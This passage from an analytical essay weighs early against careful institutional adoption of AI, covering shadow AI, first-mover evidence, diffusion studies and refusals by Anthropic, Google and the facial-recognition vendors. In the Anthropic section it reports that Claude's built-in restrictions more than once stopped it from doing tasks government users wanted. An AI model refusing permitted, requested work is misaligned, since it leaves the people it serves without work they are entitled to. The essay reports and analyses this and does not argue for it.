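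The extra losses were much larger at banks with weak risk management. Mihov and McLemore's short account for the Richmond Fed, *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?* (2025), suggests that AI amplifies weaknesses a bank already has. Weak controls are common, with about half of large U.S. banks falling short in a confidential regulatory review described in Fortune's *Half of large U.S. banks are failing on operational risk* (2024).

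This is good evidence that care matters once a bank has AI. It is only indirect evidence for premise 4, which also requires that the weakly managed banks adopted AI first. Supervisors may be making it harder for such banks to do so. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that American bank examiners now ask about AI governance, supplier risk and "kill switches" for turning a system off. Banks that expect these questions have a reason to prepare answers before they install AI.

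### AI that nobody approved

Official adoption dates can also mislead, because staff may start using AI long before their employer adopts it. A count of software built into patient records does not include this shadow AI. In 2024, 43.7 percent of hospitals were delayed adopters, and some of them surely had doctors typing questions into a public chatbot.

In 2023 the British Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive official data into generative AI tools. By then, according to *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026), staff across government were already using the tools for policy drafts and letters, and sensitive data had reached outside companies. Employees can start using a new tool in minutes, but an office needs months or years to write and apply a rule. The paper develops a theory of such failures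 and adds no new data, so its account of 2023 depends on the documents it cites.

*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It draws on interviews with 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian organisations that run energy, water and communications services, 13 of them in the public sector. One would expect these organisations to be careful, since a failure could cut off a city's water and the law requires them to manage such risks. Their official adoption of AI was slow and tightly controlled.

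Only one of the 27 reported no shadow AI, and it had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. Elsewhere, interviewees described using unapproved tools as routine, and one guessed that 80 or 90 percent of staff did it. People used public chatbots to draft reports, summarise regulations and help with code. One interviewee admitted to using an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report.

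Slow approval was part of the reason staff used unapproved AI tools. Some organisations plan in five-year cycles, and their regulators set budgets about as often, so a tool that appears in year two may not be funded until year six. Staff facing deadlines used the tools on their phones. Others were working around databases from the 1980s. Several interviewees said that managers' enthusiasm for AI had encouraged people to experiment before any rules existed.

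Staff in these organisations used AI despite the formal caution, which meant they did so without approval or a contract, and often without a record. They uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and draft regulatory submissions to public chatbots, and in one case code containing personal information, which was a privacy breach. If an error in a chatbot's summary later ended up in a maintenance plan, investigators might be unable to discover that a chatbot had been involved.

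The harm so far seems modest. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no major incident and no sign of staff secretly running autonomous agents. But they interviewed mostly senior people, who may not know what happens in a control room at night and have some reason to play down breaches in their own organisation. The interviews covered three sectors in one country, so they are better evidence of how shadow AI works than of how common it is. Salahuddin and colleagues repeat a widely quoted figure that over 80 percent of workers use shadow AI, but it comes from a survey by UpGuard, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem.

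Supporters of early adoption can fairly use this evidence against a ban. Several interviewees warned that blocking a tool on work computers moves its use to personal phones, where managers "can't see it at all". The one organisation that reported no such use may have stopped it, or may only have lost sight of it. Another organisation monitored its network and recorded more than 1,300 alerts about data leaving in one month. Its record looks far worse, but it knows which departments use chatbots and what they upload.

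The same interviews suggest that early adoption is not a complete solution. In several organisations, staff kept using public chatbots after their employer had bought an approved one, usually Microsoft Copilot, because they found the approved one less capable or were used to the public ones. Suppliers also switched on new, unassessed AI features in approved software.

An institution can find out about shadow AI without adopting any AI itself. A hospital that is still testing AI scribes can check its network logs to see which chatbots staff open at work, and use an anonymous questionnaire to ask what they use on their phones. If it finds that a third of its doctors use a public chatbot for patient notes, it has a strong reason to offer a supervised pilot in one clinic while the tests continue.

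## Does an early lead last?

Most of the hospitals that planned in 2024 to start using generative AI within a year had apparently done so by 2025. But two hospitals with the same AI scribe may differ a lot in how well their doctors use it, and the one that started first also has an extra year of recordings and corrections. Whether that matters depends on whether use builds influence (premise 2) and whether an early lead lasts (premise 3).

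### A fixed delay and a growing gap

Suppose AI capability doubles every six months and one institution always stays a year behind another. If the leader starts with 1 unit of capability, after two years it has 16 and the follower has 4. After three years, the leader has 64 and the follower has 16. The leader has four times the follower's capability both times, but the gap grows from 12 units to 48.

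Vaintrob worries about this widening gap in units, but the ratio stays constant at 2^(L/d), where L is the delay and d is the time capability takes to double. With a six-month doubling time, a year's delay gives a ratio of 4 and a three-month delay gives about 1.4.

The right measure of a lead in capability depends on the task. In a direct contest, the ratio matters. If criminals always attack a bank with AI four times as capable as its fraud filter, the bank's position is bad but doesn't get worse. The gap in units matters when work piles up. Suppose companies write reports with the newest AI, a regulator checks them with AI that is a year old, and each unit of capability handles 1,000 reports a year. The regulator leaves 12,000 reports unchecked in year two and 48,000 in year three.

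Many tasks have a fixed standard, and a slower adopter is at a disadvantage mainly until it meets that standard. For example, a hospital can rely on an AI scribe once the scribe makes fewer errors than a tired doctor, even if a neighbouring hospital has a better one. The slower hospital reaches that point a year later, and its neighbour's lead is worth much less from then on.

For data, the ratio is usually the better guide, because the millionth corrected note improves the software less than the thousandth. For norms, neither measure helps much. A bank that starts a year late may have little say if its regulator finished writing the rules during that year, but almost as much say as anyone if the regulator hasn't started.

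The calculation also assumes that the follower never catches up. A hospital that spends a year testing a scribe and then buys the current version has the same software as its neighbour. It stays a year behind only if every later version has to pass another year of tests. It could therefore gain more by shortening the retests than by skipping the first test. In the example, cutting each retest from twelve months to three would reduce the neighbour's lead from a factor of 4 to a factor of 1.4.

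The hospital cannot buy a year of practice along with the software, or the records that a year of use would have produced.

### Pioneers and fast followers

Researchers have tested the value of being first mostly on companies that sell products. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-mover advantages*, traced any lasting advantage to three sources: a technological lead, control of scarce assets, and customers' cost of switching to a rival. In a later chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), they include a fourth, network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. They advise being suspicious of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without naming the mechanism.

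Only some of these mechanisms help an institution that uses AI. A hospital that starts early may build up skill and may beat its neighbour to hiring the one local specialist who can evaluate AI. Switching costs protect the supplier, because they make it harder for the hospital to leave. Network effects help everyone who uses the popular product, including those who join late.

Even sellers often lose an early lead. Until the 1990s, most studies found that pioneers kept large market shares, but those studies used databases that included only surviving companies, which classified themselves. In one database, 52 percent of firms called themselves pioneers. For *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis instead read articles and books written while each market was forming, so they could identify pioneers that had since vanished.

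In the 36 product categories with full data, 47 percent of pioneers had failed. The average pioneer had 10 percent of the market, compared with about 30 percent in earlier studies, and only 11 percent of pioneers still led. In categories that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years.

The companies that led each market during its early growth did far better. Only 8 percent of them had failed, and 53 percent still led. On average they had entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the post-war categories. For example, Chux sold disposable diapers from 1950, and Procter & Gamble, which makes Pampers, entered in 1961.

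This comparison makes followers look more successful than they typically are, because Golder and Tellis picked out the early leaders by their market share, which leaves out followers that entered at the same time and failed. Their results are good evidence that going first does not secure a lead and that a company can arrive years late and still win, but poor evidence that the average company gains by waiting. They also measured market share rather than profit, so some of the pioneers that disappeared may have earned a good return first.

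The evidence on profit is more favorable to pioneers. Lieberman and Montgomery's chapter cites a 2003 study in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. A hospital that kept a lead in AI for 12 years could shape much of how its region used the technology. But the study used the database in which half the firms called themselves pioneers, so the true period may be shorter.

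Leads seem to be shorter where technology changes quickly. *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, an article in the business school magazine UCLA Anderson Review, describes European mobile phone companies that pioneered second-generation networks but lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Samsung led through several generations of memory chips by investing the high early profits from each generation in the next. A hospital that learns to use one year's AI scribe and then stops investing is more like the phone companies.

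Followers can also spend less by learning from pioneers. Edwin Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, and that they copied 60 percent of such innovations within four years. A hospital that waits to buy an AI tool can hire a nurse who has already used it elsewhere, or ask an early buyer what went wrong. It will learn less if the early buyers never measured their errors.

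Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", according to UCLA Anderson Review. He suggests that industry giants should probably aim to follow fast, and that following late is probably a bad goal. If that carries over to hospitals, those that wait a year to test are in a reasonable position, and those with no plans have more to worry about.

### Arriving late and using less

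The record of late adoption is longer for countries. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, followed 25 technologies, from spinning machinery to the internet, across 139 countries. They plotted each country's use of each technology over time to distinguish a late start, which shifts the curve later without lowering it, from lower long-run use, which makes the curve level off lower.

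They found that the delays shrank over two centuries while the differences in use grew. The table shows what their fitted trends imply for technologies invented a century apart. Depth of use means how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, after adjusting for national income.

| Year of invention | Delay before arrival, Western countries | Delay before arrival, other countries | Depth of use in other countries, as a share of the Western level |
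|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1920 | 17 years | 27 years | 33% |

The gap between Western countries and the rest in when new technologies arrived fell from 42 years to 10. Yet average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the level elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the patterns of arrival and use account for about three quarters of that rise. Much of the widening came from late arrival in the nineteenth century and from shallow use in the twentieth.

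An early lead in building a technology doesn't guarantee heavy use. According to *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious*, by the think tank CSIS, French and German carmakers had an early engineering lead, but high costs and limited roads confined their cars to a niche market.

Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged. Scarce credit or bad roads could limit use whether a technology came early or late, so their results do not show that a late start causes shallow use. Two hospitals in one city also have much more in common than two countries do. For institutions, the useful lesson is only that a survey of who has AI can show a gap closing while the gap in actual use widens.

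Newer technologies may not follow this pattern. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extend the analysis to 31 technologies. They estimate that developing economies use 4G mobile networks at 135 percent of the level in advanced economies, and 3G networks at 98 percent. *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, presents such figures as evidence that poorer countries can use digital technology more intensively than rich ones.

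That overstates the result, because the mobile figures include everyone who lives within range of a network, even people who own no phone. For personal computers, Fink and colleagues count machines, and they put developing economies at only about half the advanced level. A count of coverage would similarly overstate the use of an approved chatbot that every civil servant could open but few do.

American hospitals went through something similar with electronic health records. A 2009 law sped up adoption by offering hospitals large payments. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that were not. Yearly adoption rose from 3.2 percent before the payments to 14.2 percent afterwards among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 percent among the others.

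Hospitals adopted electronic records faster than they put them to full use. Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2017), in *Electronic Health Record Adoption in US Hospitals*, found that 80.5 percent of hospitals had at least a basic system by 2015, but only 37.5 percent used their records for at least eight of ten ways of measuring their own performance, such as tracking patient safety. Critical access hospitals were less likely than others to reach eight, because a subsidy had paid for their software but not for the staff to make much use of it.

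The early figures on AI are more encouraging for small hospitals. In the 2025 survey by Richwine and colleagues, hospitals that used AI reported an average of 9.4 uses out of a possible 16, such as scheduling, billing codes and discharge summaries. Critical access hospitals that used AI reported about as many uses as comparable larger hospitals. Hospitals in multi-hospital systems reported 1.6 more uses than independent hospitals. But the survey counts a hospital where three doctors have tried an AI scribe the same as one where 300 use it daily, so it could miss a gap like the one that opened with electronic records.

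### Learning that builds on itself

Institutions that adopt AI late might never use it deeply, because they never build enough absorptive capacity, the ability to make use of what others have learned. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a company develops much of this ability through its own research. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to see what a new discovery is worth, and so never return to the field. They called this "lockout".

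They also doubted that hiring could solve the problem quickly, because some of the necessary knowledge is about the company itself. A newly hired AI specialist would not know, for example, that the night staff on one ward ignore most alerts. This is a good reason to expect an early lead in skill to last.

Their evidence for it is indirect. They examined research spending by American manufacturers and found patterns consistent with companies doing research partly to learn from others. They did not follow companies that had fallen behind to see whether any recovered.

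A hospital can also build absorptive capacity before it adopts generative AI. Statisticians who have spent years checking predictive models against the hospital's own patients already know how to draw a fair sample and recognize a misleading accuracy figure. Most of the fast followers with predictive AI had that sort of experience. A hospital that has never evaluated software lacks it, and waiting a year will leave it no better prepared unless someone spends that year learning.

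Research on AI users is mixed. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI tool that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the newest and least skilled gained most. When the tool went down, agents who had used it for some time still did better than before they got it. So practice left them with some skill of their own, as premise 2 predicts.

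The same study counts against premise 3. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. If AI can pass on skills that quickly, people who start late may catch up quickly. But the study measured experience in the job, not experience with AI, so this is only a hint. Customer support also has a clear measure of success, whereas a benefits agency might take years to learn which of its AI summaries had misled people.

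For whole businesses, the best evidence of a lasting lead comes from factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used census data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Factories became less productive at first after adopting AI, partly because they had to reorganise their work. Those that had adopted it before 2017 and survived grew faster in the long run. As with Golder and Tellis's pioneers, this result is limited because the early adopters that closed are missing from it. The AI in these factories also predates chatbots.

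At least at first, using chatbots made little difference to workers' pay or hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with payroll records. Two years after chatbots became popular, it found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations, and it ruled out average effects above 1 percent. Early users may still have learned something, since pay can lag behind skill, and later tools are much more capable. But the result suggests that an institution that stayed out for those two years missed less than its competitors may have claimed.

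None of these studies compares institutions that differ only in the year they started using generative AI. Together they provide moderate evidence that practice builds skill, but only weak evidence that latecomers cannot catch up.

### When records keep a leader ahead

Data might give an early adopter a longer-lasting lead than skill does. If nothing interrupts a data feedback loop, the hospital or supplier with the most users keeps extending its lead.

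Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, explain why a lead built on data lasts less often than people expect. The data has to add a lot to the product's value, keep adding value as it accumulates, and not go out of date quickly, and rivals must be unable to buy it or copy the improvements it makes possible. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits in a few days, so a new rival soon works as well. Data keeps its value much longer in driver-assistance software, because rare road situations keep turning up and each one matters for safety.

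An invented example shows how diminishing returns limit a lead. Suppose a scribe's errors fall by a tenth each time the number of corrections doubles. One supplier has 400,000 corrections and makes 8.1 errors per 100 notes, while another has 100,000 and makes 10. If both collections grow eightfold, the rates fall to 5.9 and 7.3. The first supplier still has four times the data and makes about a fifth fewer errors, but its lead has shrunk from 1.9 errors per 100 notes to 1.4.

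Late adopters also lose less data when a tool works from ordinary records than when using the tool creates the records. A hospital that delays buying sepsis software still collects temperatures, blood tests and diagnoses every day, and can use years of them to test the software when it is ready. If it delays buying an AI scribe, though, it will never have recordings of the consultations it held in the meantime. Even so, the corrections that early adopters make to a scribe's notes may lose much of their value when the supplier replaces the underlying model.

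The best evidence that data from public institutions can strengthen AI companies comes from China. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) studied facial-recognition companies that won contracts with public security agencies. A company working for a police force with many surveillance cameras could train its software on much more video than one working for a force with few. They compared how the companies' software output changed after contracts with each kind of force.

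Companies with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software, and more government software, than companies with data-poor contracts. A system trained to pick out faces in police video can also help a shop or an office block control who comes in. Any government contract brings money and prestige, so comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of the data from those benefits.

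This strongly supports premise 2 for one kind of data, but it is less clear how far the finding extends. For face recognition software, faces filmed in Shanghai are much like those filmed by a shop's camera in Chengdu, whereas a tool trained on one hospital's diagnosis codes may make mistakes at a hospital that codes differently. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman also counted software products, which does not measure how good they were. A police force that keeps its video could offer it to a different company next time, so the first company's lead depends partly on the force's choices.

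The Chinese case should still worry careful institutions. The police did not ask everyone who walked past a surveillance camera for consent, and they would have had far less video to share if they had. Where data of this kind improves a product, suppliers gain most from customers who ask the fewest questions about sharing it. A careful hospital that refuses to share recordings protects its patients, but if less careful hospitals share theirs, the best AI scribe on the market may be trained on those recordings.

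### The adopter or its supplier

The companies that supplied surveillance software to the Chinese police gained data and a wider range of products to sell. In many institutions, the supplier is similarly well placed to keep the gains from early use.

Most hospitals buy their AI from outside developers. Among American hospitals using AI in 2025, 75 percent had some from their record system's supplier and 88 percent had some from other outside developers. Of the same hospitals, 51 percent reported developing tools themselves, but Richwine and colleagues think these were mostly adjustments to commercial models, such as writing better instructions. Few of these hospitals are therefore likely to own a model that improves with their data.

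Hospitals rely more on outside suppliers for generative AI than for predictive AI. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 55 percent had developed some of it themselves, compared with 29 percent of those using generative AI. The share using other outside developers was 68 percent for predictive AI and 85 percent for generative AI. Early practice at building predictive models may therefore transfer less well to generative AI than hospitals hoped, although the skill of testing models should still be useful.

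A hospital's older purchases also affect what it can do with AI. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals with Epic's record system were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to use generative AI, after adjusting for size, finances and other differences. Among hospitals that used AI, Epic's customers reported about two more uses. Some of this difference may exist because better-run hospitals chose Epic. But a hospital that picked another supplier ten years ago may now get new tools later, however careful or eager its managers are, and switching record systems would be expensive and disruptive.

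Hospitals depend on their record supplier more for some tasks than others. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77 percent relied solely on their record supplier. Of the hospitals with a chatbot for patients, 83 percent relied solely on other sources. Hospitals have more room to compare products and bargain when buying a chatbot, because it needs less information from the record system.

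Federal agencies also depend on outsiders, especially for fully deployed AI. Contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed uses with a known developer. Their share is lower in projects at earlier stages, and Brookings offers two possible explanations. Agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, in which case the contractors' share will fall as the newer projects mature. Or in-house teams may be able to build a trial version but need a contractor to deploy it widely. More than half of the entries in the 2025 inventory list no developer, so the true share could be quite different.

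If the second explanation is right, an agency that starts early learns how to run trials, while its contractor learns how to run the finished system. The agency may then have to pay the same contractor again when the system needs changing. The early start does build capability, but the contractor holds much of it, and the agency loses access to that part when the contract ends.

Late adopters can benefit from what a supplier learns from earlier customers. In the customer-support study, the AI had learned from past conversations, and it spread the habits of the best agents to the weakest. The best agents gained little from it. The same could happen with hospitals. If a teaching hospital's specialists spend a year correcting an AI scribe and the supplier is allowed to learn from their corrections, a small hospital that buys the scribe a year later gets the benefit. This reduces the teaching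 hospital's lead over the small hospital and increases the supplier's lead over its competitors.

This weakens the case for a careful institution to adopt early to stay ahead of less careful ones, but it may strengthen the case for adopting early as a public service, because careful users' corrections would improve the tool for everyone. Either way, the careful hospital should specify in the contract whether the supplier may use its corrections and what it gets in return.

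A careful institution's tests also produce valuable data. A hospital that compares 1,000 notes written by an AI scribe with recordings of the appointments has a list of what the scribe invented or left out, with a person's judgement on each case. A hospital that adopted the scribe faster may have 100,000 notes that doctors approved between patients, many without reading them closely, but those notes are no use for finding the errors the doctors missed. If the careful hospital keeps its 1,000 checked notes and the recordings, it can run every new version on the same recordings, see within days whether the scribe has improved, and compare a rival product before the contract comes up for renewal.

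## Who sets the terms when a careful actor refuses?

The hospital that keeps its 1,000 checked notes gains skill and data whatever its neighbours think, but it influences norms only if others respond to what it does. Refusals are a good test of this, because whoever takes up the refused work may accept fewer limits or may feel pressure to accept similar ones. Several refusals since 2018 are documented well enough to show whether the work went ahead, who did it and on what terms.

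### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the 2026 dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War, Anthropic was a supplier and the department was the adopter. Judge Rita Lin recounts the early history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic allowed them more than it allowed ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

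In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Hegseth then ordered "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services, in the memorandum of 9 January 2026 that also set the 30-day goal for new models.

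On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and gave him three days to agree. If he didn't, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that same day.

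Hegseth applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each use in a different court. On 27 August Lin struck down the label under the first law. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The first law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. On the morning Anthropic received its formal notice, a senior official had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

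On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second label two to one. It applied a 2018 law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier's good intentions make no difference under that definition. It also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

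The majority also had practical worries. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users wanted. A model that refuses a request during a military operation could lead to deaths. But the government's main example in Lin's court came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

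Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was about deception and sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

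The military moved work from Anthropic to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon's technology chief was saying 90 percent of its classified AI work had left Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal at the end of August. The refusal therefore changed little about how much AI the military used.

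### The limits OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two match Anthropic's, but the two companies protected them differently.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Listed uses are off limits | All lawful purposes |
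| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; since 2 March, no deliberate tracking |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not direct weapons on its own where law or policy requires human control |
| Enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, plus safeguards that OpenAI runs on a cloud system and its own security-cleared staff |

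OpenAI's wording on weapons is looser than Anthropic's. If the department's policy allowed a certain weapon to act without human control, that wording would not forbid it. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. It also says that a system running only in the cloud cannot power fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the weapon itself.

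OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that the government can legally buy Americans' data from brokers, and that analysing enough of it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. It also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement.

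The new wording covers only intentional surveillance. Anthropic's worries included Claude collecting more information about Americans than its user intended. For example, an analyst might ask an AI system to map a foreign suspect's contacts and receive profiles of 400 Americans. This result would worry Anthropic but might not breach OpenAI's contract.

Anthropic's refusal almost certainly made these limits public. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that users rallied behind Anthropic and pushed Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, and that OpenAI published its contract details under this pressure. The surveillance amendment came three days after the two companies' positions became easy to compare, and it closed the gap that Jain had described. Without a public dispute, few people outside the department would have known about the gap.

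The refusal may also have strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position. Anthropic had been the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks, and the department had just given itself six months to replace it. A second failed negotiation would have hurt the department more than the first.

There is less reason to think that Anthropic's refusal led to OpenAI's red lines themselves. OpenAI says several other AI companies generally share them, so it might have asked for them anyway. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post by thezvi that draws partly on private sources, says OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic, so the two never compared terms. OpenAI's contract also kept the phrase "all lawful", which Anthropic had rejected. Neither side has published the drafts that would show how the terms changed.

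It is also uncertain how well the limits work. The Intercept (2026) criticizes OpenAI for offering no proof that they do. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", based on records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) argues that OpenAI's control of its cloud system may constrain the military more in practice than Anthropic's written limits would have. If she is right, replacing Anthropic with OpenAI led to tighter limits, the opposite of what people fear when a careful actor walks away. But this depends on OpenAI using its control, and outsiders cannot check whether it does.

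The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes OpenAI's safeguards less secure. The department had complained that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails, and the majority accepted that a supplier's power to restrict its product can be a supply-chain risk. That reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to OpenAI, which runs its own safeguards and can update them at any time, so its limits may last only as long as the department tolerates them.

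### What carries over to adopters

When an AI supplier refuses a job, the buyer still wants it done and looks for another supplier, but when an institution declines to use AI for its own work, AI may not be used for that work at all. If a county court declines to use AI to recommend sentences, no rival court can take its cases. A bank that declines to set interest rates by AI may lose customers to its competitors. The objection to restraint that someone else will step in is therefore much weaker for public bodies that have sole charge of their task than for hospitals and firms that compete.

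An adopter also has a better claim to set the limits. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks of AI. That is a serious objection to a company limiting what an elected government may do, but it supports an agency that restrains itself, because the agency is exercising its own authority. Such restraint may also add to the agency's legitimacy.

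Three practical lessons do carry over:

- A narrow refusal is easier for others to take up than a broad one. Anthropic kept offering to do nearly everything else, and within days people could hold OpenAI to the same two points. For a hospital, "no AI scribe may keep recordings after 30 days" works better than "no AI".
- Written limits need someone to check them. Anthropic could not see whether the department kept to its terms. A hospital that forbids staff to paste notes into chatbots is in the same position if it never looks at its network logs.
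- Refusers keep some influence if others need them. In April, weeks after the label, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, for finding and fixing security flaws. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news reports cited in Lin's order said that the NSA and the space agency NASA had begun using it.

The dispute also hurt adopters who had no part in it. Within about a week of Trump's order, the Treasury had removed Claude and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended it. An office that had spent six months testing Claude on its own files would have had to start again with another model. Testing two suppliers' products from the beginning costs more, but it protects an office against losing access to one of them and against price increases.

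Anthropic says the label that followed its refusal has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). If the ruling stands, other suppliers will have a strong reason not to offer limits on use, and careful agencies will find fewer products that have them. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls regulation by contract "profoundly inadequate". Whichever side had won the negotiation, two parties would have set surveillance rules for everyone else.

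### Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is an older case. The Pentagon began Maven in 2017 to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. After the contract became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war". In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

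Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over much of the work, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which helps officers find and choose targets. Google's exit probably delayed the project a little without shrinking it.

It is hard to say whether Palantir took less care than Google would have, because neither company's testing is public. But the move from Google to Palantir changed who could object. Google had a large workforce with mixed feelings about military work, and some employees would have noticed and protested as Maven moved from sorting video to choosing targets. Most of Palantir's staff had joined knowing who its customers were.

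The protest may have influenced the Pentagon's rules. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon needed engineers from companies like Google, and a public quarrel gave it a reason to reassure them. But defence officials had other reasons to write principles, and the timing alone does not prove a link.

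Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and by 2026 its Gemini model was on the military's AI portal, before ChatGPT or Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). A norm that one company adopts voluntarily can disappear when that company changes its mind. Support for the limit lasted longer among the people who had asked for it. In March 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief in their own names in support of Anthropic.

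### Police facial recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large technology companies stepped back from police facial recognition within four days. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon paused police use of its product for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law grounded in human rights governed its use. Researchers had already shown that many of these systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces.

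Police forces kept using the technology, and Clearview AI was the company that drew the most attention. It had copied billions of photographs from social media and other websites without asking the people in them, and its software let officers search them for a match. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that the database held 30 billion images and that American police had run nearly a million searches. Regulators in several European countries have fined the company. By most measures, including consent, it was far less careful than the three companies that left.

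The link between the exits and Clearview's growth is weak. In January 2020, five months before the three companies acted, the New York Times reported that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using Clearview in the previous year. Microsoft said it had not been selling to police departments, and many forces bought from specialist suppliers such as NEC and Idemia. Clearview also searched the open web, so it could find people whom the police had never photographed. It would probably have grown about as much if Amazon had stayed.

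The three companies hoped to achieve more than that. Amazon said its pause might give Congress enough time to write rules, and Microsoft tied its return to a law. Their restraint gave others a chance to set a norm, but Congress passed no such law.

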